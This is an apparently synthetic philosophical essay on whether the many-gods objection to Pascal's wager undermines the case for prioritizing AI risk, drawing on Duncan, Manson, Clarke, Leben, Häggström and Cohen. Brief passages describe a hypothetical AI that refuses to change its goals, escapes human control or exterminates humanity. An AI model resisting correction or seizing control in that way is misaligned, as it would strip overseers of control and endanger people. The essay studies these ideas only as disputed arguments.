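# The many-gods objection and rival speculative scenarios in the case for prioritizing AI risk

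## Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection

Pascal's wager is an argument for betting on God, which the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) set out in his unfinished notes, the *Pensées*. He argued that an infinite reward is worth pursuing even when it is very unlikely. The best-known reply is the many-gods objection, which holds that other gods are possible too, and that some of them would reward different behavior or punish people who took Pascal's advice. The argument for putting catastrophic risk from advanced AI ahead of other problems also multiplies a very large stake by an uncertain probability. Derek Leben made the parallel explicit in 2020. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, reports his argument that a chance of infinite loss from AI outweighs the benefits of developing it. Critics now object that if a speculative AI disaster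 counts, so do other speculative disasters, including some that attempts to make AI safe would cause. Does the objection that defeats Pascal's wager also defeat the case for AI safety work, meaning research, policy or advocacy intended to lower the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI?

### Pascal's bet

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

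Suppose a friend offers to flip a coin, pay you $10 if it lands heads, and take $1 from you if it lands tails. Your credence in heads is 0.5, so the expected value of accepting is (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50, and the expected value of refusing is $0. You can't win $4.50 on a single toss, but you can use the figure to compare the two choices. On the standard theory of rational choice, you should pick the one with the higher expected value.

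Pascal treated belief in God in the same way. He thought that "Reason can decide nothing here", so he asked what a person stood to gain or lose by each choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, Alan Hájek reconstructs the argument as a table with two choices and two ways the world could be. Wagering for God means believing in him, or at least taking steps toward belief, such as going to mass. In the table, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are finite amounts of value, good or bad, whose exact size makes no difference.

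| | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ | finite |

The expected value of the top row is (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞. Infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding or subtracting something finite does not change it, so credences of 0.9, 0.01 and one in a trillion all give the same result. Pascal began with even odds, but his argument requires only a credence above zero, and many philosophers hold that only a contradiction deserves a credence of exactly zero. The bottom row contains nothing infinite, so wagering for God has an infinitely higher expected value, whatever worldly pleasures it requires giving up.

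### The other gods

The problem is in the right-hand column, where "God does not exist" means only that Pascal's God, the God of the Catholic Church, does not exist, so any other god still might. The French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." A Muslim can replace salvation with paradise in Pascal's table, keep the rest of the arithmetic, and conclude that everyone should wager for Islam.

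Diderot's rival was an established religion, and later writers added more. J. L. Mackie suggested in 1982 that salvation might lie with the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Hájek points out, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, that a rival god threatens the wager only if it offers an infinite reward, since otherwise the gods who do will outweigh it, and that this seems to rule out Kali and Odin. The conditions for salvation must also conflict. If a common core of belief satisfied all the gods, a person could adopt it and stop worrying about the details.

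Other rival gods are invented. James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy they are to invent by imagining, for every real number, a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. This yields infinitely many gods, though philosophers dispute whether a god with no tradition behind it deserves any credence.

Another version of the objection posits an opposite god, who rewards the behavior Pascal warned against. In 1983 Michael Martin described a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. William James raised a less whimsical possibility, suspecting that God might deny the infinite reward to anyone who believed for Pascal's mercenary reasons. A god who condemns prudential belief and prefers honest doubt goes only slightly further than James's. Leslie Stephen used such a god to argue against the wager in 1898, and David Hume had already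 remarked that a deity who took offense at human folly would spare only the philosophical skeptics. In 1994 Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober proposed a version without a god, in which some undiscovered law of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain.

Some of these rivals damage the wager more than others, as the philosopher Craig Duncan showed in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018) by adding them to the decision table one at a time. If the table includes one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims, both religions have infinite expected value and unbelief still has a finite one. Pascal can no longer say which religion to choose, but he can still say that the atheist is making a mistake. Adding a generous god who saves everybody gives unbelief infinite expected value too, but the believer can reply that an unbeliever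 wins only if the generous god exists, whereas a Christian wins if either that god or the Christian god exists.

Only the opposite god removes this last advantage. In the table below, Pascal's God saves those who wager for him, the opposite god saves those who don't, and everyone else gets a finite outcome.

| | Pascal's God exists | The opposite god exists | No god exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
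| Wager for God | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Wager against God | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |

Both rows now have infinite expected value, so the rule "pick the act with the higher expected value" doesn't favor either one. If people who bet on the wrong god go to hell instead of ceasing to exist, each row contains both a positive and a negative infinity. Because ∞ − ∞ is undefined, the bettor cannot even call the two choices equal.

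### Infinite and finite stakes

The tie in that table does not depend on how likely the opposite god is. If Pascal's God has a credence of one in ten and the opposite god has a credence of one in a trillion, the two rows still tie, because a trillionth of infinity is infinity. Pascal used this arithmetic to make his God's improbability irrelevant, and his critics can use it for any god.

Antony Duff and Hájek found that once infinite value enters the calculation, practically every act has the same expected value. A person who tosses a coin, and wagers for God only if it lands heads, has half a chance at an infinite reward. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as the wager itself. So does ignoring the question and going out for a hamburger, since there is some small chance that the person will end up believing anyway.

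Duncan uses a lottery to show what goes wrong when a prize has infinite value. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. You can choose one of two free tickets: SAFE BET pays if somebody draws a black marble, and LONG SHOT pays if somebody draws the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, you should obviously take SAFE BET. If the prize is infinite happiness, the two tickets have the same expected value, but SAFE BET is still obviously better. Duncan concludes that the infinite value is the problem and replaces it with *H*, a finite number large enough to dwarf every worldly pleasure but still subject to ordinary multiplication. SAFE BET is then worth nearly a million times as much as LONG SHOT.

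Hájek objects that giving salvation a finite value misreads Pascal, who believed that nothing could be better than salvation, whereas any finite reward could be larger. Duncan replies that the finite number only models how far salvation exceeds worldly goods and does not measure it. This dispute matters much less for catastrophes than for theology, because the stakes in a catastrophe are usually enormous but finite, such as a number of lives or future years.

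Some invented figures show what changes when the stakes become finite. Let salvation be worth 1,000,000 units, from whichever god it comes. Let a life without any god be worth 50 units to someone who spent it in church and 60 to someone who did not, and let betting on the wrong god be worth nothing. Hold the credence in Pascal's God at 0.01 and vary the credence in the opposite god:

| Credence in Pascal's God | Credence in the opposite god | Expected value of wagering for God | Expected value of wagering against God |
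|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,049 | 1,059 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,049 | 10,059 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 10,048 | 30,058 |

With infinite rewards, every entry in the last two columns would be ∞. With finite rewards, the opposite god weakens the case for wagering by an amount that depends on how probable he is. When he is ten times less likely than Pascal's God, wagering remains by far the better choice. When he is three times more likely, wagering is the worse choice. In the middle row, the two large prizes offset each other exactly, so the decision depends on the ten units of worldly comfort that the churchgoer gave up, which are too small to matter in the other rows.

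By Duncan's algebra, wagering for God is the better choice only if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than the worldly sacrifice it requires, where *p* is the credence in Pascal's God and *q* the credence in the opposite one. If *H* is large enough, the sacrifice hardly matters and the choice depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*, even slightly. In Duncan's example, *p* is 0.00002 and *q* is 0.00001, and wagering for God is still far better.

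Puzzles remain even when the stakes are finite. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invented and named in 2007, a tiny credence in an enormous payoff seems to oblige a person to do something absurd. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, while the contents of the wallet are worth one, so Pascal hands it over. In a later version, the philosopher Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger draws his pitch from research on human extinction and humanity's long-term potential. One reply to the mugger adapts the many-gods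 objection by imagining, for each mugger, another who would pay just as much if Pascal kept his wallet. The reply works only if such opposites balance exactly, which needs a separate argument.

### Two defenses of the wager

The two strongest defenses of Pascal both begin by giving up his claim that the size of the credence makes no difference. Jackson summarizes the first as "probability matters" in *Pascal's Wager*, a short introduction to the subject. Anyone choosing between a 90% chance and a 10% chance of the same infinite good would take the 90% chance, so someone faced with many gods should wager on the one whose religion seems most likely to be true. George Schlesinger proposed a rule of this kind in 1994 as a tie-breaker between options of infinite expected value. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule was ad hoc because nothing in the theory of expected value supports it.

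Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, try to meet that complaint with a method and not just a rule. They assume that a human being can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any one moment, so an infinite reward must be a finite daily amount that goes on forever. Two such rewards can then be compared by the ratio their totals approach over longer and longer periods. A heaven worth 100 units a day is worth 100 times as much as a heaven worth 1 unit a day, no matter how long both last. The ratio also weights each reward by one's credence in it.

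In one worked example, a man called Peter has to choose among eight simplified worldviews. His credence is 0.5 in atheism, 0.2 in a universalism that sends everyone to heaven, 0.1 each in Buddhism and in a view loosely taken from Plato, 0.03 each in Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 0.01 in Christianity. Over one year or a hundred, atheism is his best bet. Over 10,000 years the Platonic view and Buddhism tie for best, and over 100 trillion years Buddhism alone is best. Beyond that, only the worldviews with an everlasting afterlife still matter, and Peter ought to choose Islam.

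Peter's case shows that "bet on the likeliest god" is only a rough version of the method. In the long run, the method ranks worldviews by the credence in each multiplied by how much depends on betting correctly if it is true. Peter finds Islam no more probable than Mormonism or Hinduism, and all three offer him the same heaven. The method favors Islam because Jackson and Rogers assign it a hell twice as bad, so choosing it avoids a worse punishment. Peter finds universalism far more probable than any of the three, but it does not help him choose because it gives everyone the same outcome.

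This partly deals with the opposite god. Jackson and Rogers include the Mougin and Sober scenario, which they label "Atheism+", and concede that a person with a high enough credence in it should remain an atheist. They add that most people will find some religion more probable, which makes that religion the better bet for them. They may well be right, but they don't argue for this claim, and their whole defense depends on it. They also accept that their wager no longer leads everyone to Pascal's God. They want to keep a reason to pay special attention to infinite gains and losses, with finite ones deciding only when the infinite ones balance.

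Duncan calls the many-gods objection "ambitious" when it claims that any credence above zero in a skeptic-favoring god is enough to defeat the wager. He thinks this version fails because SAFE BET is better than LONG SHOT, so the skeptic has to show that the god who favors skeptics is about as probable as the god who favors Christians. Most people would expect the skeptic-favoring god to be far less probable, since a few philosophers invented him to argue against the wager, while the Christian god has a scripture and two thousand years of worshippers.

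But Duncan thinks that a "modest" version of the objection survives and still defeats the wager. He argues that if God must be morally perfect, a god who saves people for their beliefs alone is very improbable, because an honest mistake about religion is morally innocent and withholding salvation for it is arbitrary. Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves salvation, so nobody can complain of not getting it. Duncan compares this to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every pupil except a child with red hair. None of the pupils has earned the candy, but leaving the child out is still wrong. He therefore puts the probability of either god at a small fraction of 1% at most, so the two probabilities can differ only very slightly.

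Duncan compares the Christian god with a god who rewards doubters. Scripture favors the Christian god, but Duncan considers it extremely weak evidence because the Gospels are inconsistent with one another, decades passed before anyone wrote them down, and other religions have their own scriptures and miracles. He sees a moral consideration in favor of the other god. The wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and in that situation the doubter is the one who follows the evidence. A god who rewards doubters therefore rewards a kind of intellectual virtue, which makes him a little less implausible than a god who withholds the evidence and then saves only those who believed without it. Duncan claims that nobody can estimate the probabilities finely enough to say which god is more probable, whether by 0.001% or some other tiny amount, and that with a prize this large the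 wager needs that information. He does not conclude that the two gods are equally probable.

A defender of Pascal could drop the assumption that God is morally perfect, since moral arguments have no force against a flawed or malicious deity. Duncan replies that the New Testament does not describe such a deity, so dropping the assumption removes the Christian's scriptural advantage along with the skeptic's moral one. His case is weaker on the value of scripture, which he rates low. He presents this as his own belief, without arguing for it at length, and invites readers who disagree to consider what would follow if he were right. Someone who gives the Gospels more weight can accept his algebra and still have a reason to wager, because on that algebra even a slight lead in probability is enough.

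## From rival gods to rival catastrophes

The wager works with any stake large enough to outweigh everything else, including a disaster. Jon Elster's *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) opens by supposing that a plausible model of the atmosphere predicts that global warming will wipe out humanity unless people drastically cut their use of fossil fuels. The probability is small or unknown, but it is "real" in a sense that Elster finds hard to spell out. The benefits of fossil fuels are many but finite, and it seems that no finite gain could outweigh a real chance of extinction, so the cuts seem compulsory.

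Elster then adds a second model, of society and the economy, in which cutting fossil fuels causes a global economic collapse that leads to nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. If the first model is reason enough to require the cuts, the second is reason enough to forbid them. "Now, what do we do?" Elster asks, and he expects readers who know Pascal to recognize the many-gods objection.

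The second model is a rival scenario, meaning any speculative scenario that somebody offers as a reason not to act on another one. Specifically, it is an opposite scenario, in which the act meant to prevent a catastrophe causes one, just as the opposite god punishes the belief that was supposed to save people. Elster stipulates that both models are plausible. That makes his dilemma more serious than one about a perverse god, but it arises only where somebody can produce a second model about as good as the first.

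### The catastrophe principle

A year before Elster's chapter, the philosopher Neil Manson had reached a more general conclusion by studying the precautionary principle, the rule that it is better to be safe than sorry when an activity might harm human health or the environment. North Sea countries adopted a version of it in 1987 to regulate pollution, and it has since influenced much European policy. Its wording varies between documents, but Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain how Manson found the same three parts in every version. A damage condition describes the harm that an activity might do. A knowledge condition specifies how much must be known about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is whatever the principle then calls for, from funding research to banning the activity.

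Different entries in the three slots produce different principles. Manson called one version the "catastrophe principle". In it, the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is as weak as it can be, so the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies the remedy. A catastrophe is "possible" in this sense if, for all anyone knows, it could happen. Turner and Hartzell point out that Pascal's advice fits the same slots if belief in God is a precaution against what might come after death.

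| | Pascal's wager | Cutting carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | Eternal suffering | Disastrous climate change |
| Knowledge condition | For all anyone knows, God punishes unbelief | For all anyone knows, emissions will cause it |
| Remedy | Believe in God | Cut emissions |
| Catastrophe the remedy might cause | A god punishes people who believe out of self-interest | Cuts cause a worldwide depression that ends in nuclear war |

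The bottom row contains Manson's objection. Suppose the bare possibility of a climate catastrophe obliges a government to cut emissions. Nobody can rule out that the cuts themselves would end in disaster. In Manson's example, which *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) repeats, the cuts cause a worldwide depression, militarist regimes take power, and a global thermonuclear war follows. Because this is also possible, the catastrophe principle obliges the government not to cut emissions, so it both requires and forbids the same policy. The same contradiction arises for any remedy, since anyone can imagine it leading to disaster.

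Manson concluded that the threat of catastrophe cannot compel anybody to adopt a remedy without knowledge that the remedy "itself does not lead to catastrophic results". *Final paper for PHIL321*, a philosophy student's essay, quotes and defends this passage. It also considers an obvious repair, a clause limiting the principle to remedies that won't cause a catastrophe of their own. The essay is right to reject this repair. If the clause requires certainty, no remedy will ever satisfy it and the principle will never apply. If it requires only that the remedy be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it relies on probabilities, and it is hard to see why the original threat should not be judged by its probability too.

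Rendall, a political scientist, blames infinite stakes for the paralysis. He discusses a dispute between two economists, Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus. In 2009, Weitzman argued that the chance of the planet warming by ten degrees, or even twenty, was small but not negligible, and suggested that it could outweigh all the likelier outcomes in a cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus replied that anybody who accepted this reasoning would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about endless possible disasters. Rendall concedes that Nordhaus would be right if the loss were infinite, and that the reasoning could then even support burning as much fossil fuel as possible. Even remote possibilities would count, and that policy might provoke voters into electing the first Green government in American history, or benevolent aliens into stepping in to save the planet.

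But Rendall treats the loss of the planet as enormous but finite, so the probabilities matter again. Raising emissions is much more likely than cutting them to impoverish the world permanently, so the case for cuts survives. Manson's objection therefore refutes only the rule that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify acting against it. It doesn't refute someone who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of happening and that the remedy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing another.

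### Precautions with hazards of their own

The philosopher Steve Clarke applied the many-gods objection to AI. In 2005 he criticized people who cited the precautionary principle to argue for halting or restricting research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. He argued that the only consistent versions of the principle are too weak to justify such restrictions, because stronger versions lead to contradictory recommendations.

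Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, develops both halves of this dilemma. His example of a weak version is the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Clarke accepts this but thinks it adds nothing new, since it only reminds people who weigh costs against benefits to include uncertain costs. His example of a strong version comes from a 1994 European conference on the seas, which declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it. This rule ignores the benefits of the activity and the dangers of the alternatives. Clarke argues that, if applied consistently, it permits neither the activity nor refraining from it.

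He distinguishes two ways a precaution can do harm. Manson's is the direct one, in which the remedy causes a new disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), put more weight on the benefits that a precaution takes away. If a regulator requires stringent tests before an effective new drug can be sold, people the drug could have saved will die. Sunstein also gave an example of direct harm. Relocating 270,000 people after the Chernobyl nuclear accident protected them from radiation but harmed them psychologically. Sunstein's hazards are mostly ordinary and well documented, so they are much harder to dismiss than Manson's depression and world war, but they are also much smaller than the end of humanity. On their own, they could outweigh the benefit of a precaution against extinction only if the precaution did very little to prevent it.

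Clarke gives two reasons why people keep using the strong principle even though it is plainly self-defeating. First, it applies to only one proposed act at a time, so a person who doesn't think to test the remedy will never notice the contradiction. Second, drawing on Sunstein, he argues that people judge how serious a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, and only a few dangers can be vivid at once. Someone preoccupied with climate change is likely to overlook what might go wrong when a government overhauls the economy to prevent it.

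In 2006, John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to escape the contradiction by ranking duties. Most moral philosophers hold that a duty not to cause harm is generally stronger than a duty to do good, so a danger that an act would create should count for more than a benefit that a precaution would forgo. This deals fairly well with Sunstein's drug, where the regulator only withholds a good. Clarke replies that it does not help with Manson's case, because the United States would be responsible both for the warming its emissions cause and for the unrest its cuts provoke. The ranking also does not always hold. Most people would throw a rock at a curious bystander if knocking him out were the only way to stop him from setting off a bomb by mistake.

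Clarke says little about AI in his 2009 chapter. He lists it first among new technologies that could both improve lives and endanger them, but his worked examples are climate policy, drug testing and genetically modified crops, and he describes no particular way AI might cause a catastrophe. His conclusion is therefore about a rule for regulating AI, and it leaves open how dangerous AI is. He recommends weighing costs and benefits by their probabilities. People who argue for AI safety work by multiplying a large stake by a credence do the same, so they can accept everything he says against the strong principle.

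The rule still has supporters in AI law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, applies the precautionary principle to AI's threat to human existence. It cites a California bill, SB 1047, whose stated purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Evidence about how a model that doesn't exist would behave can only be indirect, so it matters a great deal how much evidence a precaution requires.

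### Whether reducing existential risk is a Pascal's wager

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or to its long-term potential. In February 2015 the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe asked on his blog, Philosophical Comment, why people who argue for spending heavily on such risks aren't all attending Mass. He reconstructed their argument in five steps, using an imagined technology such as the means to settle other planets:

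1. The technology might prevent some existential catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be extremely bad.
3. So, if it were otherwise going to happen, preventing it would be extremely good.
4. So, in that case, having a working version of the technology would be extremely good.
5. So there are good reasons to spend substantial resources on finding out whether the technology can work and, if it can, on building it.

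This argument relies on the catastrophe and the technology's ability to prevent it being possible, without considering how probable either is. Munthe objected that innumerable catastrophes are possible, as are innumerable technologies that might prevent them. No society can bet heavily on them all, and if it divided its money evenly, each would get too little to matter. He compared this problem to that of the many possible gods who each demand exclusive worship. He added that money spent on preventing an unlikely catastrophe could instead go to proven ways of reducing poverty.

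Munthe's objection differs from Manson's because it uses competing scenarios, which involve different catastrophes that call for the same money, people or attention. These scenarios don't suggest that preventing one catastrophe causes another, so they show only that the argument can't determine where to spend, not that the spending is harmful. In a follow-up post a few days later, Munthe agreed that a more careful case for taking such risks seriously could avoid the comparison with Pascal, though its conclusion would be less obvious.

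The posts led to a public debate in Stockholm with Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, who discussed the posts in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The debate also led Munthe to write a longer treatment of precaution, *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019). The last chapter of Häggström's book considers how much to sacrifice for the sake of future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between no disaster and one that kills 99%, because a few survivors could be followed by a vast number of later generations. In his review of the book, Lars Bergström (2016) describes Häggström as drawn to the conclusion that humanity should spend nearly everything it can on preventing extinction, but also as resisting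 it because it might ask too much of people alive now.

Häggström illustrates the difficulty with a case retold in *Harbingers of Doom*, Debunking Denialism's hostile ten-part review of the book. A US president learns that there is a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic somewhere in Germany will set off a doomsday weapon. Bombing the whole country would remove the danger. Nick Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives. That is far more than the population of Germany, so the calculation favors the bombing. Häggström rejects it, holding that there are some things nobody may do, whatever the result of the calculation.

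Section 10.4 of the book then denies that the case for reducing existential risk is a Pascal's wager. According to the review, it does so on the grounds that the many-gods objection, which works against Pascal, does not carry over to existential risk, and that an unknown probability need not be low.

The reviewer rejects both. In response to the first, the reviewer writes that "we can invent an arbitrary large number of such scenarios", giving the German lunatic as an example, and adds that an argument can be of the same kind as Pascal's without sharing all its weaknesses. In response to the second, the reviewer points out that Pascal himself thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so an unknown probability makes the two arguments more alike.

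The second reply is right about Pascal but does little to weaken Häggström's case. Pascal could leave the probability unspecified because he was multiplying it by infinity. With a finite stake, the probability has to be estimated, and an unknown probability might turn out to be one in five. The first reply is more serious. Anybody can invent scenarios, and an argument that counted every one of them would fail for the reasons Manson gave. But the lunatic is a poor example of a rival, since nothing about him suggests that AI safety work is dangerous or that its money should go elsewhere. The example shows how easily someone can attach a huge stake to a tiny probability. To undermine the case for prioritizing AI risk as rival gods undermine Pascal's wager, the critic needs scenarios about as well supported as the AI scenario.

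In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) repeats that he is not making a Pascal's-wager type of argument and refers readers back to section 10.4. Most of the paper defends the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal and would tend to keep it. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will judge any change of goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually refuse to change. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had disputed this reasoning, arguing that a machine intelligent enough to escape human control could also reflect on its goals. The reasoning may be wrong, but Müller and Cannon can examine it apart from the size of the disaster. There is no comparable reasoning to examine for Cargile's god who prefers contemplating a real number.

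### An AI wager that changes sides

Hájek and Jackson report only the first half of what Leben wrote. Leben begins *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* with the warnings in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a small black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely but would not call it impossible. Leben asks how probable the destruction of humanity has to be before it outweighs an activity's benefits.

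Leben lists four standard objections to Pascal's wager, including the many-gods objection, and calls each "extremely effective". He sets them aside as irrelevant because his purpose is to borrow the wager's structure. His one change is to add a plausibility threshold, which excludes stories like the black hole. Any event above the threshold that would bring infinite loss then outweighs every finite benefit. Leben thinks it plausible that AI will destroy humanity, because its values would probably conflict with human ones and extermination would be the easiest way to settle the conflict. He counts this as an infinite loss and calls it Catastrophe α. So far, the argument implies that people should not create AI.

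Leben then introduces Catastrophe β, in which humanity dies out because it did not create superintelligent AI. He gets the idea from Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which people spread across the universe with the help of AI until the only threat left is the death of the universe. If humanity needs such a machine to survive every threat it will face, refusing to build one is also fatal. Leben puts the probability of β well above the threshold, though he describes this as a personal credence. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only the finite gains, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favor building AI.

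Leben dismisses the many-gods objection, then makes a version of it himself. Catastrophe β counters the argument against AI as the opposite god counters Pascal's wager, and the resulting tie has the same defect. On Leben's figures, both choices are infinitely bad, so finite gains can't make either one better. If he treated the losses as huge but finite, they would offset each other only if extinction were equally probable whether or not people built AI. A probability threshold can't establish that, because two scenarios can both clear it when one is fifty times as probable as the other.

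Leben's choice between creating AI and never creating it is also narrower than the one AI safety work presents. Somebody who fears both of his catastrophes has reason to want AI built eventually and safely, and research on how to do that does not in itself bring about Catastrophe β. The scenario would count against safety work only if the work delayed AI so long that another disaster came first.

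### Asking for more than a possibility

Most defenders of precaution require more than mere possibility. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, an early advocate of giving prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss, applied this rule only to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", not to fearful fantasies. Rendall, who builds on Jonas, asks for a known causal mechanism. For most acts, he writes, there is no more reason to think that acting will end in catastrophe than that abstaining will. He considers climate change an exception, because both theory and measurement suggest that high concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than low ones. He also counts thermonuclear war as an exception and thinks there are, for now, only a few others. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* considers a formulation that also requires a "scientifically plausible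 mechanism". Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, argues that precaution, properly understood, never obliged anyone to respond to mad threats that are merely possible.

Stephen Gardiner's version, from 2006, is the most elaborate. Under it, decision-makers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Because this rule compares policies, it avoids the contradiction that Manson found. Gardiner limits it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and face some outcomes they could hardly accept. He also requires the outcomes to be realistic. Clarke thinks this is the best attempt so far, but says Gardiner admits to making little headway on how to tell realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. Clarke's main objection is that the rule doesn't apply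 to the dispute over genetically modified crops, because people in that dispute care a great deal about feeding the world. The rule seems not to apply to AI either, if the potential gains include those on Leben's list.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests instead that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Some people compare warnings about AI with Pascal's mugging, and Price replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those probabilities deserve some trust, his reply answers the charge that the case for AI safety work relies on tiny ones.

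Turner and Hartzell agree that the slightest suspicion of harm is too little to invoke the principle, partly because intuitions about harm have so often been wrong. People long believed that forest fires always damage the environment, for example, but ecologists now think otherwise. The principle could instead require some preliminary evidence that an activity will cause a harm, and some reason to think that the harm would be serious. But Turner and Hartzell find no clear answer to how much evidence is enough, which they call the threshold problem. They warn that a stricter requirement excludes more fantasies but also more of the uncertain cases that the principle was supposed to handle. If the requirement is strict enough, nobody can invoke the principle until the science is settled, and by then ordinary cost-benefit analysis is sufficient.

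A lax requirement makes it hard to choose a remedy. Turner and Hartzell point out that the less anyone knows about how an activity would cause a harm, the less anyone can know which precaution would prevent it. Someone who knows only that AI might somehow end in catastrophe has a reason to worry, but can't yet tell whether a given piece of safety work would make the catastrophe more or less likely.

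## Three ways a rival scenario can weaken the case for AI safety work

Critics use rival scenarios to make three different arguments against AI safety work. The first is that the work could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. The second is that other catastrophes deserve funding just as much. The third is that anyone who takes such scenarios seriously would have to act on absurd ones too. These arguments have different conclusions, so an advocate who answers one may not have answered the others. They are easy to confuse because a critic can make all three within a few paragraphs.

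### A stranded alien

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, described a rival scenario in a 2023 essay on Pascal's mugging and AI safety. A stranger claims to be an alien who needs $20 to repair a broken-down ship and promises to return with $1 bazillion in resources, which will bring utopia to the human race. The chance that this is true is tiny, but Cohen supposes that the expected value of paying is still $1 million, so anyone who trusts the calculation should pay. He finds this logic consistent but stupid. If everybody on a planet reasoned this way, con artists posing as aliens would soon take all the resources. He suggests telling the stranger that you would gladly help a real alien, so you need to see some evidence before you risk wasting the money on a fake one.

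Cohen then responds to people who believe that nobody should work on AI because it will inevitably bring about armageddon and any work on it can only hasten the disaster. He calls both premises "rank speculation" and says that "just as plausible counterfactuals can be made in the opposite direction". In one, AI brings utopia, so people should build it as soon as possible. In another, safety research delays the disaster by decades or centuries, so people should do as much of it as they can.

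These stories weaken the case for AI safety work less than they might seem to. The utopia story counts against slowing AI down, which is only one kind of safety work, and the story about safety research is a reason to do more of that research. Cohen approves of researchers who build AI with a strong focus on safety, and mocks people who make a show of working on safety without building any AI. He also thinks it reasonable to expect that the methods that help with today's smaller safety problems will work best on the largest ones. He therefore does not believe that the opposite stories balance each other, and he never argues that they are "just as plausible", as the objection requires.

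### Cancellation, competition and proving too much

Cohen's counterfactuals are a form of what can be called the cancellation argument. Applied to AI safety work, it runs:

1. AI safety work might prevent a catastrophe.
2. The same work might cause a catastrophe that is just as bad.
3. The work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, and would change it by the same amount either way.
4. So the expected effect of the work on catastrophes is zero.
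5. So the size of the stakes gives nobody a reason to do the work.

If this argument is sound, the stakes give no reason to support or oppose the work, and the decision depends on lesser considerations, such as its cost. Almost anyone can accept the first two premises, since they only describe possibilities. The third is a claim about probabilities, which a critic has to defend separately.

The warning about wasting money on a fake alien is closer to a competition argument, which uses competing scenarios:

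1. An AI catastrophe would be so bad that people have a reason to spend money, time and attention on preventing it.
2. Other catastrophes would be about as bad, and the same resources would do at least as much good if people spent them there.
3. People can't spend the same resources twice.
4. So the size of the stakes gives nobody a reason to put AI first.

This conclusion is weaker, since a person can accept it and still think that AI safety work does a great deal of good. But fully answering the cancellation argument would not refute it, because even if advocates proved that their work could never backfire, they would still have to show that it does more good than the alternatives. Munthe's complaint about innumerable possible catastrophes is an objection of this kind, and so is his point about poverty, since the better use of the money need not be preventing a catastrophe.

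Cohen's planet of credulous people suggests a different complaint, that the reasoning proves too much:

1. The case for AI safety work depends on the rule that a large enough stake justifies an act, however unlikely the act is to make a difference.
2. That rule would also justify acting on absurd scenarios, because anybody can attach a large enough stake to one.
3. A rule that justifies acting on absurd scenarios is a bad rule.
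4. So the case for AI safety work depends on a bad rule.

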